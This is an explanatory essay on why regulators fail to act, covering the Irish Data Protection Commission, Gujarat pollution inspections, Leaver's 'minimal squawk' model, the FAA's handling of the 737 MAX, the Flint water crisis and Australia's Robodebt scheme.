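Estimates of how many cases the DPC decides depend heavily on what one counts. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. By its own figures, the DPC had concluded about 65% of the cross-border complaints it was handling as lead authority by the end of that year. Both figures can be right, because many complaints end in a settlement between the user and the company, without a draft decision. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but it does not establish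 whether the company broke the law in its treatment of other users.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) argues that companies challenge its every step in court, so a hurried decision would not survive an appeal. It also points out that only ten of the 47 authorities consulted in the Facebook case objected to parts of its draft other than the size of the fine, which is a fair answer to the charge that it was alone in its view of the contract argument. The DPC has imposed more in fines than any other EU authority, including €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, although the DPC had proposed no fine in that case and the European Data Protection Board ordered it to impose one.

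The EU adopted new procedural rules in November 2025 that will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The Facebook draft took about 40 months, so the new limit would have cut at least a year from it. The lead authority must also share its view of the main issues early, which should reveal legal disagreements before years of work have gone into one position. But the rules do not provide any investigators, and an authority with too few could meet the deadline by investigating less. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly. This avoids the lead-authority problem but makes the staffing of the Commission's AI Office more important.

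### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Agencies that miss violations usually ask for more inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what extra inspections achieve, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they had also run the experiment on private auditors. The regulator had strong powers, including closing a plant or cutting off its utilities, but too few inspectors to visit plants as often as the rules required.

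*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, describes an experiment on 960 highly polluting plants. Researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to a treatment group and provided the resources to inspect them at the prescribed minimum rate. Each treated plant was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose where the added inspections went. Treated plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479, but their compliance rose only slightly.

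According to the working-paper version of the study, the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite a plant for breaking pollution standards if the plant was assigned extra inspections. An agency that reported its inspections and citations to a legislature would have seemed to be doing twice as well. But the extra inspections did not make the regulator more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions around five times the limit, and it largely reserved costly penalties for them. For a plant moderately over the limit, the extra inspections raised the chance of a citation but barely raised the chance of a penalty that would cost more than cleaning up.

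The regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the worst plants. Duflo and colleagues found that when the regulator chose where to send inspectors, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. They used the data to model how plants and the regulator respond to each other. In the model's simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

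This is good evidence against prescribing a minimum number of inspections for every plant, but weaker evidence against hiring inspectors. The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose where they went, so it does not show directly what would have happened if the regulator had chosen where to send the additional inspectors. Their visits would probably have achieved more than the random ones, but perhaps less than the existing ones, because the regulator was already making frequent visits to the plants it most suspected. The estimate of three times also depends on the model being right.

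Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, though its discretion still worked. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This fits their earlier result in the same state, where emissions fell once private auditors had reason to report accurately. An agency with a little more money may therefore do better to spend it on finding out who is breaking the law than on visiting more firms.

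New York is a harder case because DCWP could choose which employers to investigate but had almost no information to guide that choice. Inspectors in Gujarat can at least see which factories have chimneys. DCWP had two complaints and a list of companies that had already published their audits. Ten more inspectors working from the same list would mostly have visited the wrong employers.

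## What officials and agencies gain by not acting

More inspectors and better information help only if officials want to use them. An official may know about a breach, have the power to stop it, and still be better off leaving it alone. Economists have two main explanations for this, which are that the industry buys the official's favour or that an honest official avoids decisions that might make her look incompetent. They lead to opposite advice about how long a regulator should hold office.

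### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) summarises the theory as the view that officials want money and sell their policies to the highest bidder.

The industry is usually the highest bidder because each member of the public has so little at stake. A price rise that costs a household a few dollars a year can be worth millions to an electricity company, so only the company will spend money to influence the decision. The reward can be a future job rather than a bribe. In 1972 another economist, George Hilton, suggested that utility regulators who did not expect reappointment went easy on companies in the hope that one would hire them.

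The theory predicts that officials will favour the industry, and more so the longer they stay in the job. As the official and the company come to trust each other, they can risk larger favours, and each can use past favours to blackmail the other. The usual remedies are therefore short fixed terms and a ban on working in the industry afterwards.

Leaver objects that public officials describe their own motives quite differently. In surveys they repeatedly say that they want to do a good job and to be seen doing one. She quotes a manager with nearly 20 years in Britain's National Health Service who had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on". Officials may flatter themselves in surveys, but this remark is less open to that doubt because it is not very flattering. It suggests that an industry could also get what it wants by playing on officials' fear of criticism.

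### A regulator who fears criticism

Leaver uses Hilton's phrase "minimal squawk" to describe how officials choose the decision least likely to bring public criticism from an informed interest group. Her model has a regulator, a company and an evaluator, who represents the regulator's future employers or professional peers.

The regulator controls the price that the company may charge. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. If costs are low, the right decision is the tough one: open a formal review and cut the price. If costs are high, the right decision is the generous one: leave the price alone. The regulator gets an estimate of the costs that may be wrong, and an able regulator's estimate is right more often. She knows whether she is able, but the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that she is or isn't.

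The game then runs in four stages:

1. The company announces which decisions it will publicise. Its best policy is to expose toughness that turns out to be mistaken and to keep quiet about generosity.
2. The regulator sees her reading and decides.
3. The company does what it announced.
4. The evaluator sees the decision and any publicity, and revises his estimate of the chance that the regulator is able. This estimate is her reputation.

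The regulator cares about both the public and her reputation, so she tries to maximise

W × (1 if the decision is right, 0 if it is wrong) + δ × reputation

W is the satisfaction she gets from a good outcome, and δ is the weight she puts on reputation.

Suppose that able regulators read the situation correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that the evaluator expects both to follow their readings. He then reasons as follows:

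- After correct toughness, her reputation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.
- After mistaken toughness, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.
- After generosity, it stays at 0.5, because both types are generous half the time and nobody tells the evaluator whether they were right.

A less able regulator whose reading favours toughness has a 60% chance of being right. If she is tough, her expected reputation is:

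0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

Generosity guarantees her a reputation of 0.5, and toughness lowers the reputation she can expect by 0.06. Toughness also raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60%. She will choose generosity if 0.06 × δ is more than 0.2 × W, which means that the weight she puts on reputation (δ) must be more than about 3.3 times the weight she puts on a good outcome (W). An able regulator with the same reading expects a reputation of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 from toughness. That is higher than 0.5, so she has no reason to choose generosity.

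This calculation covers only one deviation, by a less able regulator whom the evaluator still expects to follow her reading. A sensible evaluator would come to expect the deviation. If less able regulators were always generous, every tough regulator would be an able one, and a less able regulator could earn a perfect reputation by being tough. In equilibrium, therefore, less able regulators whose readings favour toughness are sometimes tough and sometimes generous, in proportions that leave them indifferent between the two.

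The damage is limited because a less able regulator only sometimes ignores a reading that favours toughness. With these abilities, she follows it at least 87% of the time, however much she cares about her reputation. The bias is larger when the two types differ more in ability. If able regulators were almost always right and less able ones were right only slightly more than half the time, the less able could ignore such readings nearly half the time.

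The bias in this model comes from one-sided publicity. The company exposes a regulator's mistakes only when they are too tough on it, so less able regulators hide their mistakes by being too generous. If the company exposed every mistake, generosity would not hide them, and these regulators would act on the evidence they had. If it exposed only mistaken generosity, they would be too tough. An investigator looking for corruption would find none, because the regulator takes no favours and the company tells no lies.

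### Longer terms and lower bills

Leaver studied the state commissions that control electricity prices in the United States to find out which theory fits real regulators better. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and the two theories predict opposite effects from longer terms. Under capture, a longer term gives a company more time to win a commissioner over, so she should open fewer reviews when costs are falling. Under minimal squawk, she should open more, because a commissioner who will not need another job for years should worry less about her reputation.

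Leaver derives the weight on reputation from the length of the term (T, in years) and the rate at which a commissioner discounts the future (i):

δ = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1)

At a discount rate of 5%, the weight is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. If a good outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 3.3, so the less able regulator in the example above would sometimes give way under a four-year term but not under a six-year one.

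The data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed their terms during those years, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies in those states facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%. Reviews were becoming rarer everywhere, but in states that kept long terms the share fell only from 57% to 25%. The difference between the two declines, 26 percentage points, is significant only at the 10% level, so on its own it is suggestive at best.

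Leaver's regressions, which control for differences between companies, commissions and states, are consistent with this. Moving from a five-year term to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most, and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. Minimal squawk predicts this pattern, and capture predicts the opposite. Each extra year of term length also lowered household prices by 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The published version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009), reaches the same conclusions.

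There are other possible explanations for the extra reviews. Companies ask for reviews when they want higher prices, and the records do not consistently show whether the company or the commission asked. But if companies had caused the extra reviews, longer terms should have come with higher prices, not lower ones. Experience is harder to rule out, since commissioners who stay longer learn how to run a review. Leaver replies that reviews dropped as soon as states cut terms, before commissioners would have lost any experience. That is a reasonable answer, though a state that cuts terms may also be changing its attitude to regulation in other ways.

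Leaver's results also count against only one version of capture, the one in which companies can buy more from officials who stay longer. Leaver accepts that the commissioners may have been open to both bribery and criticism, and that companies found criticism more effective.

If Leaver is right, short terms, the standard remedy for capture, could make regulators more timid by bringing their next job closer. After scandals at Italy's central bank in 2005, the economy minister proposed limiting the governor to five years. Leaver warns that this might make a governor more anxious to avoid criticism from the banks. A ban on industry jobs would not help much, because a commissioner may be trying to impress a university or a law firm instead. Leaver recommends longer terms and appointing fewer mid-career professionals who depend on the good opinion of their peers. She does not recommend jobs for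 life, because bribery might become the bigger problem once officials had no reputation to protect.

Her other proposals are easier to accept because they would help whether officials fail to act out of fear or corruption. A government could pay consumer groups to expose decisions that mistakenly favour companies, which the companies themselves will never do. It could also commission public audits that publicise officials' good decisions as well as their mistakes. Both measures would make it harder for officials to avoid criticism by not acting.

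### From prices to safety

Leaver's evidence concerns electricity bills, so applying it to safety enforcement is an inference, but the parallel seems close. If a safety regulator mistakenly orders a recall, a closure or a grounding, the company has lawyers and a press office to object. Mistaken leniency often stays hidden, because the harm may never happen or nobody may trace it to its cause. For example, the job applicants in New York could not criticise the city for ignoring software they had never heard of.

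But officials can also face criticism from grieving families, reporters and legislators when a fatal accident exposes mistaken leniency. An official who expects this may keep a safe product off the market to protect herself. The bias therefore depends on which mistakes other people are likely to notice, so officials will probably be too lenient about slow, scattered harms and too strict about sudden, deadly ones.

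In 2018 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, left an aircraft in service after its own staff had predicted a series of fatal crashes. By the reasoning above, aviation regulators should be among the least likely to be so lenient.

### A regulator that shares its work with the company

An agency that both promotes and polices an industry has a reason to be lenient even if its officials' careers don't depend on it. The agency can count revenue or sales every year, but not the accidents it prevents. The body that oversaw the Deepwater Horizon rig had this conflict because it also collected royalties from the drilling it policed. Governments have the same conflict when they regulate AI companies while hoping to profit from them or to beat foreign rivals.

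The FAA's two roles were different. It approves new aircraft designs, and it must act if an approved aircraft turns out to be dangerous. Acting may imply that the approval was a mistake. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, manufacturers' employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the rules. At Boeing, which made the 737 MAX, the programme's lead administrator was a company vice-president.

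There is a good case for delegation. The people who designed an aircraft understand it better than anyone else, and the FAA would have to hire many engineers to replace them. Those engineers would repeat routine checks when they could be studying the riskiest parts of the design. The FAA's safety record had also long been excellent, as even the inspector general who criticised the agency over the MAX acknowledged.

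Delegation still fails two of the three tests suggested by the pollution monitors in China and Gujarat, because the manufacturer employs and pays the people who do the checking. The reliability of the checks then depends on the third test, whether somebody independent rechecks the work. The FAA could recheck the work only if Boeing told the agency what had changed.

One of the changes was to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could lower the nose. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) notes that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA on this change.

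In a later review, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The office also found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967.

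### Fifteen predicted crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system.

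The FAA quickly issued an emergency directive, which FlightGlobal dates to 7 November. It reminded pilots how to respond if the part of the tail that controls the plane's pitch started moving on its own. By then, the agency had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes the FAA's estimate of the danger if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every two years, even assuming that 99 pilots out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty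 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. Under the FAA's method, any figure above 0.02 requires at least a directive, which the agency had already issued.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which it expected to finish by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the next few months. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor again triggered MCAS, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

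The prediction sounds damning, but the FAA was deciding about the months until July, not the next 30 years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one for every 9,400 or so years of service by a single aircraft:

4,800 × 30 / 15.4 = 9,351

By March 2019 there were 387 MAX aircraft. At that rate, eight months of service by all of them would carry a risk of about 3%:

387 × (8 / 12) / 9,351 = 0.028

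This figure is rough and would be higher if the 30 years included the time Boeing needed to build the fleet. But a 3% chance of one crash is easier to accept than a prediction of 15 crashes, and may be closer to how the people making the decision saw it.

The FAA's predicted crash rate was far lower than the rate up to then. About 240 of the aircraft existed when the Lion Air flight crashed, 17 months after the MAX first carried passengers. Even if all 240 had been flying throughout, that was one crash in 340 years of combined service, more than 25 times the predicted rate. A single crash cannot establish a rate, and the FAA expected its directive to help, but a gap that large was still a good reason to doubt the assumptions behind the prediction.

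The weakest assumption was that only one pilot in 100 would fail. Of the two crews who had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, one had crashed and the other had needed help. If crashes rise in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, as seems likely, assuming one in ten would have raised the 3% risk to nearly 30%. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he had once asked several FAA pilots for such a number, got hugely varying answers, and settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average.

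Boeing had better evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could not find any record of having told the FAA.

On 17 December, two weeks after the estimate, Boeing told FAA officials about two other gaps. Its analysis of combined failures had not covered false sensor data, and it had not redone the analysis after strengthening MCAS. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the rules. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing agreed in a draft review of MCAS's certification dated 8 February 2019. The office was partly judging its own work, but it may well have been right about the rules. If so, a manufacturer could follow them and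 still build a dangerous aircraft.

### Why the FAA kept the aircraft flying

FAA officials have given several reasons for their decision. Stephen Dickson, who headed the agency by the end of 2019, told Congress that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* adds that officials considered pilots' reaction times and how soon Boeing could change the design. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that pilots "are part of the system" and that regulators rely on them to do certain things.

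Regulators count on pilots to handle some failures, and a temporary instruction followed by a permanent repair makes sense for many defects. But the directive and the risk estimate both relied on the same untested belief about pilots, so the estimate could not show whether the directive would work.

Dickson's other reason was weaker. He testified that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later confirmed in written answers that the FAA knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. Investigators took another year to publish their full findings, but the FAA did not need them to see that the same thing could happen again.

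The committee's Democratic staff call the FAA's failure "regulatory capture" in their report. Bahrami's career is the sort of evidence people usually cite for capture. He had worked for McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, and between two periods at the FAA he was a vice-president of a trade association that represents Boeing. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". But he was away from the FAA for most of the MAX's certification, and he told investigators that he did not know the details of the risk estimate. This suggests that he paid too little attention, which is a different problem from trading a decision for a reward.

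Other reviewers saw less wrongdoing. Two senior Republicans on the same committee said that the FAA had followed its certification process, and that some of the assumptions behind it now needed another look (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020)). HSToday reports that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the crashes were consistent with its usual methods for assessing risk. That clears the officials of bending their procedures for Boeing, but the same procedures could lead to the same decision again.

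The minimal squawk model fits part of this case. A grounding in December 2018 would have brought immediate complaints from Boeing and the airlines, and if the fix had then arrived on time, nobody could have proved that the grounding had saved a life. But the model describes officials who think the tough decision is probably right and give way. Here, the FAA's estimate made an optimistic assumption about pilots, so officials could sincerely believe that grounding was unnecessary. Bad information from Boeing and a poor estimation method explain much of the decision without reference to officials' motives.

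The days after the second crash are a better test, because the FAA's inaction was conspicuous by then. Other countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA declared it fit to fly, and the FAA did not ground it until 13 March, three days after the crash. By waiting, the agency risked loud criticism, which an agency mainly afraid of criticism would have avoided. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the inspector general found that the agency had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overridden its staff's recommendations. Its officials prided themselves on being "data-driven", but they demanded much stronger evidence to ground the aircraft than to let it fly.

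### The reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the law required changes at the FAA and strengthened staffing in the division that oversees Boeing. The FAA also agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's review of the certification and promised to complete them by 2025.

More staff would help the FAA recheck Boeing's work, but they would still need reliable information. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An investigation by the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests. The FAA had little evidence on how pilots respond to such a failure when it made its 2018 estimate, and Boeing, which had the most to gain from a good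 result, was now in a position to influence that evidence.

The Act also required the National Academies of Sciences to review how the FAA estimates the risk of a crash. The reviewers made 13 recommendations, including independent peer review of important estimates and a proper effort to measure how crews behave in emergencies. They found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in its own method. FAA managers declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with them. The Columbian quotes a man who had pushed for the review and whose niece died in the Ethiopian crash. He accused the agency of continuing to "stonewall". The refusal is hard to defend, because the estimate was the reason for the review and a frank discussion was unlikely to harm the FAA's reputation more than the crashes already had.

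The FAA acted differently in the next emergency. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The FAA says it grounded the model "within hours", and it then refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. After two crashes and years of hearings, people were watching for mistaken leniency, and the agency acted much as Leaver's model predicts for cases where the victims are the ones who complain. The agency may also have learned from 2018, and a missing panel is easier to understand than a software fault.

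The FAA's routine oversight was still weak. In October 2024, nearly four years after the Act, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the agency's processes "not effective". The report made 16 new recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The FAA had become quick to ground aircraft after a visible failure, such as a hole in the fuselage, but it was still poor at finding defects in Boeing's factories, where a missed problem brings no criticism until a part fails in flight.

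## How governments deny harms they have evidence of

Once the public notices a harm, officials can no longer avoid criticism by ignoring it, so some dispute it instead. In Cohen's terms, they may deny that it happened (literal denial), that it is what others say it is (interpretive denial) or that they need to act on it (implicatory denial). Officials in Flint, Michigan, and in Australia's welfare departments did all three. Later inquiries obtained many of their documents, so we can often compare what they said with what they knew at the time.

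### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014 Flint, a city of nearly 100,000 people, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. Emergency managers appointed by Michigan's governor made the switch to save money. Detroit's water contained an additive that coats pipes and protects them from corrosion. Flint did not use one, so its water corroded the pipes and picked up lead. Lead can lower children's IQ and is not safe at any level.

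The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires large water systems to control corrosion. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) enforced the rule under the supervision of a regional EPA office. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), MDEQ staff told the EPA in February 2015 that Flint had an optimised corrosion control programme. This was a literal denial. In April they admitted that Flint had no corrosion control but argued that the rule did not require any yet, which was an interpretive denial.

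The MDEQ reasoned that a city with a new water source could first test its water for two six-month periods. EPA staff replied that Flint was an existing system and had to treat its water continuously. Even under the MDEQ's reading, testing could excuse a city from corrosion control only if lead stayed at or below 5 parts per billion (ppb). The first round of tests, reported in January 2015, found 6 ppb, and the MDEQ responded by requiring another six months of tests.

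### Two missing samples

Under a separate federal limit, a city must warn its residents and start replacing lead pipes if more than 10% of its water samples contain over 15 ppb of lead. Officials check this by calculating the 90th percentile, the level that 90% of the samples do not exceed.

Flint's second round produced 71 samples, eight of them above 15 ppb. To find the 90th percentile, one sorts the samples from lowest to highest and counts nine-tenths of the way up:

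0.9 × 71 = 63.9, so the 64th sample, which was 18 ppb

State officials had the city leave out two samples, of 104 and 20 ppb. That left 69:

0.9 × 69 = 62.1, so the 62nd sample, which was 11 ppb

The official result was therefore 11, and the city did not have to warn its residents or replace any pipes.

This was also an interpretive denial, because officials accepted that the two readings existed but denied that they counted. They excluded the reading of 104 because the home had a water filter, which was a poor reason to discard a high result, since filters normally remove lead. They excluded the reading of 20 because it did not come from a single-family home. This was a better reason, because the rule tells cities to sample the homes most at risk. But the city had no accurate list of homes with lead pipes, so officials could not show that the other 69 samples came from high-risk homes either.

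Leaving out either sample would have been enough to bring Flint within the limit, because seven samples out of 70 is exactly 10% and the rule applies only above 10%. Even an honest correction could have had this effect, so a result of 11 ppb should not have reassured anyone. It was also more than twice the 5 ppb at which the city had to control corrosion.

### Warnings inside and outside the EPA

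In June 2015 a scientist in the EPA's regional office drafted an interim report on lead levels in Flint's water and the lack of corrosion control, and recommended responses for the agency. By then the office knew of at least four homes with lead above 15 ppb. A senior official told the head of the office that it was working with the state towards an agreement on treatment. The head later said that nobody had conveyed how serious the problem was, and that no widespread threat to health was apparent at the time.

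The office also received 87 complaints about Flint's water between May 2014 and January 2016, 30 of which mentioned lead. Staff sent form letters telling residents to contact the MDEQ or the city. Six residents waited more than a year for a reply, and the EPA Office of Inspector General found no record of a reply to another 11. This was implicatory denial, since the letters passed the complaints to someone else without disputing them. Staff explained that people often complain about the colour or smell of their water, which has little to do with lead. That may be true of most complaints, but it does not explain the response to the 30 that mentioned lead.

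In July a state spokesman told Michigan's public radio network that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax". Over the next two months a private researcher found more than 15 ppb of lead in the water of 43 homes, including one with more than 1,000 ppb, and a local doctor found that lead levels in Flint children's blood had risen. The city went back to Detroit's water in October, but by then the pipes were so damaged that lead stayed above the federal limit until late 2016.

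The EPA issued an emergency order over the Flint water crisis on 21 January 2016. The inspector general concluded that the agency had the "authority and sufficient information" to do so seven months earlier, according to WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis* (2018). By September 2017, the state and federal governments had spent more than $400 million on the crisis.

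### What the Flint inquiries and courts decided

The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that MDEQ staff had misinterpreted the law, but it did not find that they had been dishonest. It described the February 2015 assurance as inaccurate without saying whether the staff who gave it knew that.

A task force appointed by the governor was harsher on the MDEQ. Its co-chair, Chris Kolb, blamed "ignorance, incompetence and arrogance", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Michigan state officials accountable in Flint water crisis*. The task force also found that the governor's office relied on incorrect information from two state departments until the departments acknowledged the extent of the problem in early October 2015 (Michigan Public, 2016). According to BuiltWorlds' *Flint Task Force Finds Fault at the Top*, the governor's staff asked about each new sign of trouble and were told each time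 that it was solved or under control. Kolb thought they should eventually have stopped believing these assurances.

State officials later denied the extent of their responsibility. The task force told them to stop implying that federal and city officials were equally to blame, according to Bridge Magazine's *Report finds ‘environmental injustice’ in Flint water crisis*.

The courts have compensated residents without establishing who knew what. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed residents to sue officials for violating their constitutional right to bodily integrity. In November 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million, nearly all of it from the state. Prosecutors had charged nine people in January 2021, including the former governor, Rick Snyder. But in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the single judge who had issued the indictments had no power to do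 so, and prosecutors abandoned the cases the following year before any jury had heard the evidence.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's inquiries went further and decided which officials had lied. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department's tax records showed only annual earnings. Its computers divided the annual figure by 26 and compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their earnings and demanded repayment unless they proved otherwise.

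Take an invented worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and correctly reports that she has no income. Suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$500. But her annual earnings are A$26,000, so averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The benefit due would then be:

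500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850 that she did not owe. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

According to a Federal Court judgment in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court approved a settlement that SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts at A$1.8 billion. Nearly all of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

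### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services ran the payments, but a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and law behind them. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces how the warning dropped out of the proposal. In February 2015 the two departments told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would require new legislation. On 27 February, Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that a revised version would not use averaging, which was a literal denial. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal and added that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income.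 A Cabinet committee approved the proposal, one of 51 from the social services portfolio, on 25 March.

By then the two officials had realised that the revised version did involve averaging, but they had accepted Human Services' argument that this was nothing new, because staff had long used averages as a last resort when they could not establish what somebody had earned. The argument is an interpretive denial, and some people at Human Services believed it. But staff had normally looked for evidence from employers and others before using an average, and the new system skipped that search.

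### What the Ombudsman heard

By the end of 2016, newspapers and welfare groups were criticising the scheme. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, began an inquiry. The Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging.

The department's first answer, on 23 February, left out the 2014 advice. On 1 March it supplied that advice, together with new advice from its lawyers that averaging as a last resort was lawful. In its covering explanation, the department said that Human Services had taken the earlier concerns into account and adjusted the process, but Human Services had made no such adjustment. The explanation was another interpretive denial, because in it the department admitted that the 2014 advice existed but implied that it concerned a different scheme.

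Catherine Halbert, the official who settled the draft, had taken over responsibility for the scheme only weeks before Christmas. She had asked two colleagues how the department came to approve it, but one did not seem to remember and the other effectively refused to help. She relied instead on the files and on an email from an official who had met Withnell in 2015, which described a "revised" proposal. Her statement that Human Services had adjusted the process probably came from that email, which repeated what Human Services had told the officials at the meeting. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that she may have believed what she wrote.

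Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who approved the draft, was in a different position because she had dealt with Human Services in 2015. The commission concluded that she knew by March 2017 that nothing had changed, and that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Wilson replied that she had relied on her staff, received hundreds of emails a day and had nothing to gain, because the scheme belonged to another department. The deputy commissioner who led the investigation inferred that she had a personal motive, because if the scheme proved unlawful, others would discover that she had let it through without proper legal analysis, and she could expect severe censure.

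The Ombudsman's April 2017 report on Robodebt identified flaws in the scheme but did not call it unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and did "more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times. The government could answer critics by citing the report, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the Royal Commission that the office would have publicly called for the robodebt scheme to be scrapped if it had seen certain documents from 2014, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Her account may be too generous to the office, which did receive the 2014 advice, although with a false explanation attached. Its staff had also drafted a passage on the scheme's legality, which the acting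 Ombudsman left out.

The Ombudsman's office had only requested documents, although it had the power to require them. The law set no penalty for an incomplete answer to a request. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* explains that it is an offence to refuse, without a reasonable excuse, to produce a document that the Ombudsman formally requires.

### Concealment, error and silence

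In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

The anti-corruption commission at first decided to take no action on the referrals. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a retired judge reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation. In March 2026 the commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It referred nobody for prosecution because a criminal court could not use the most important evidence that the two had given in the commission's hearings.

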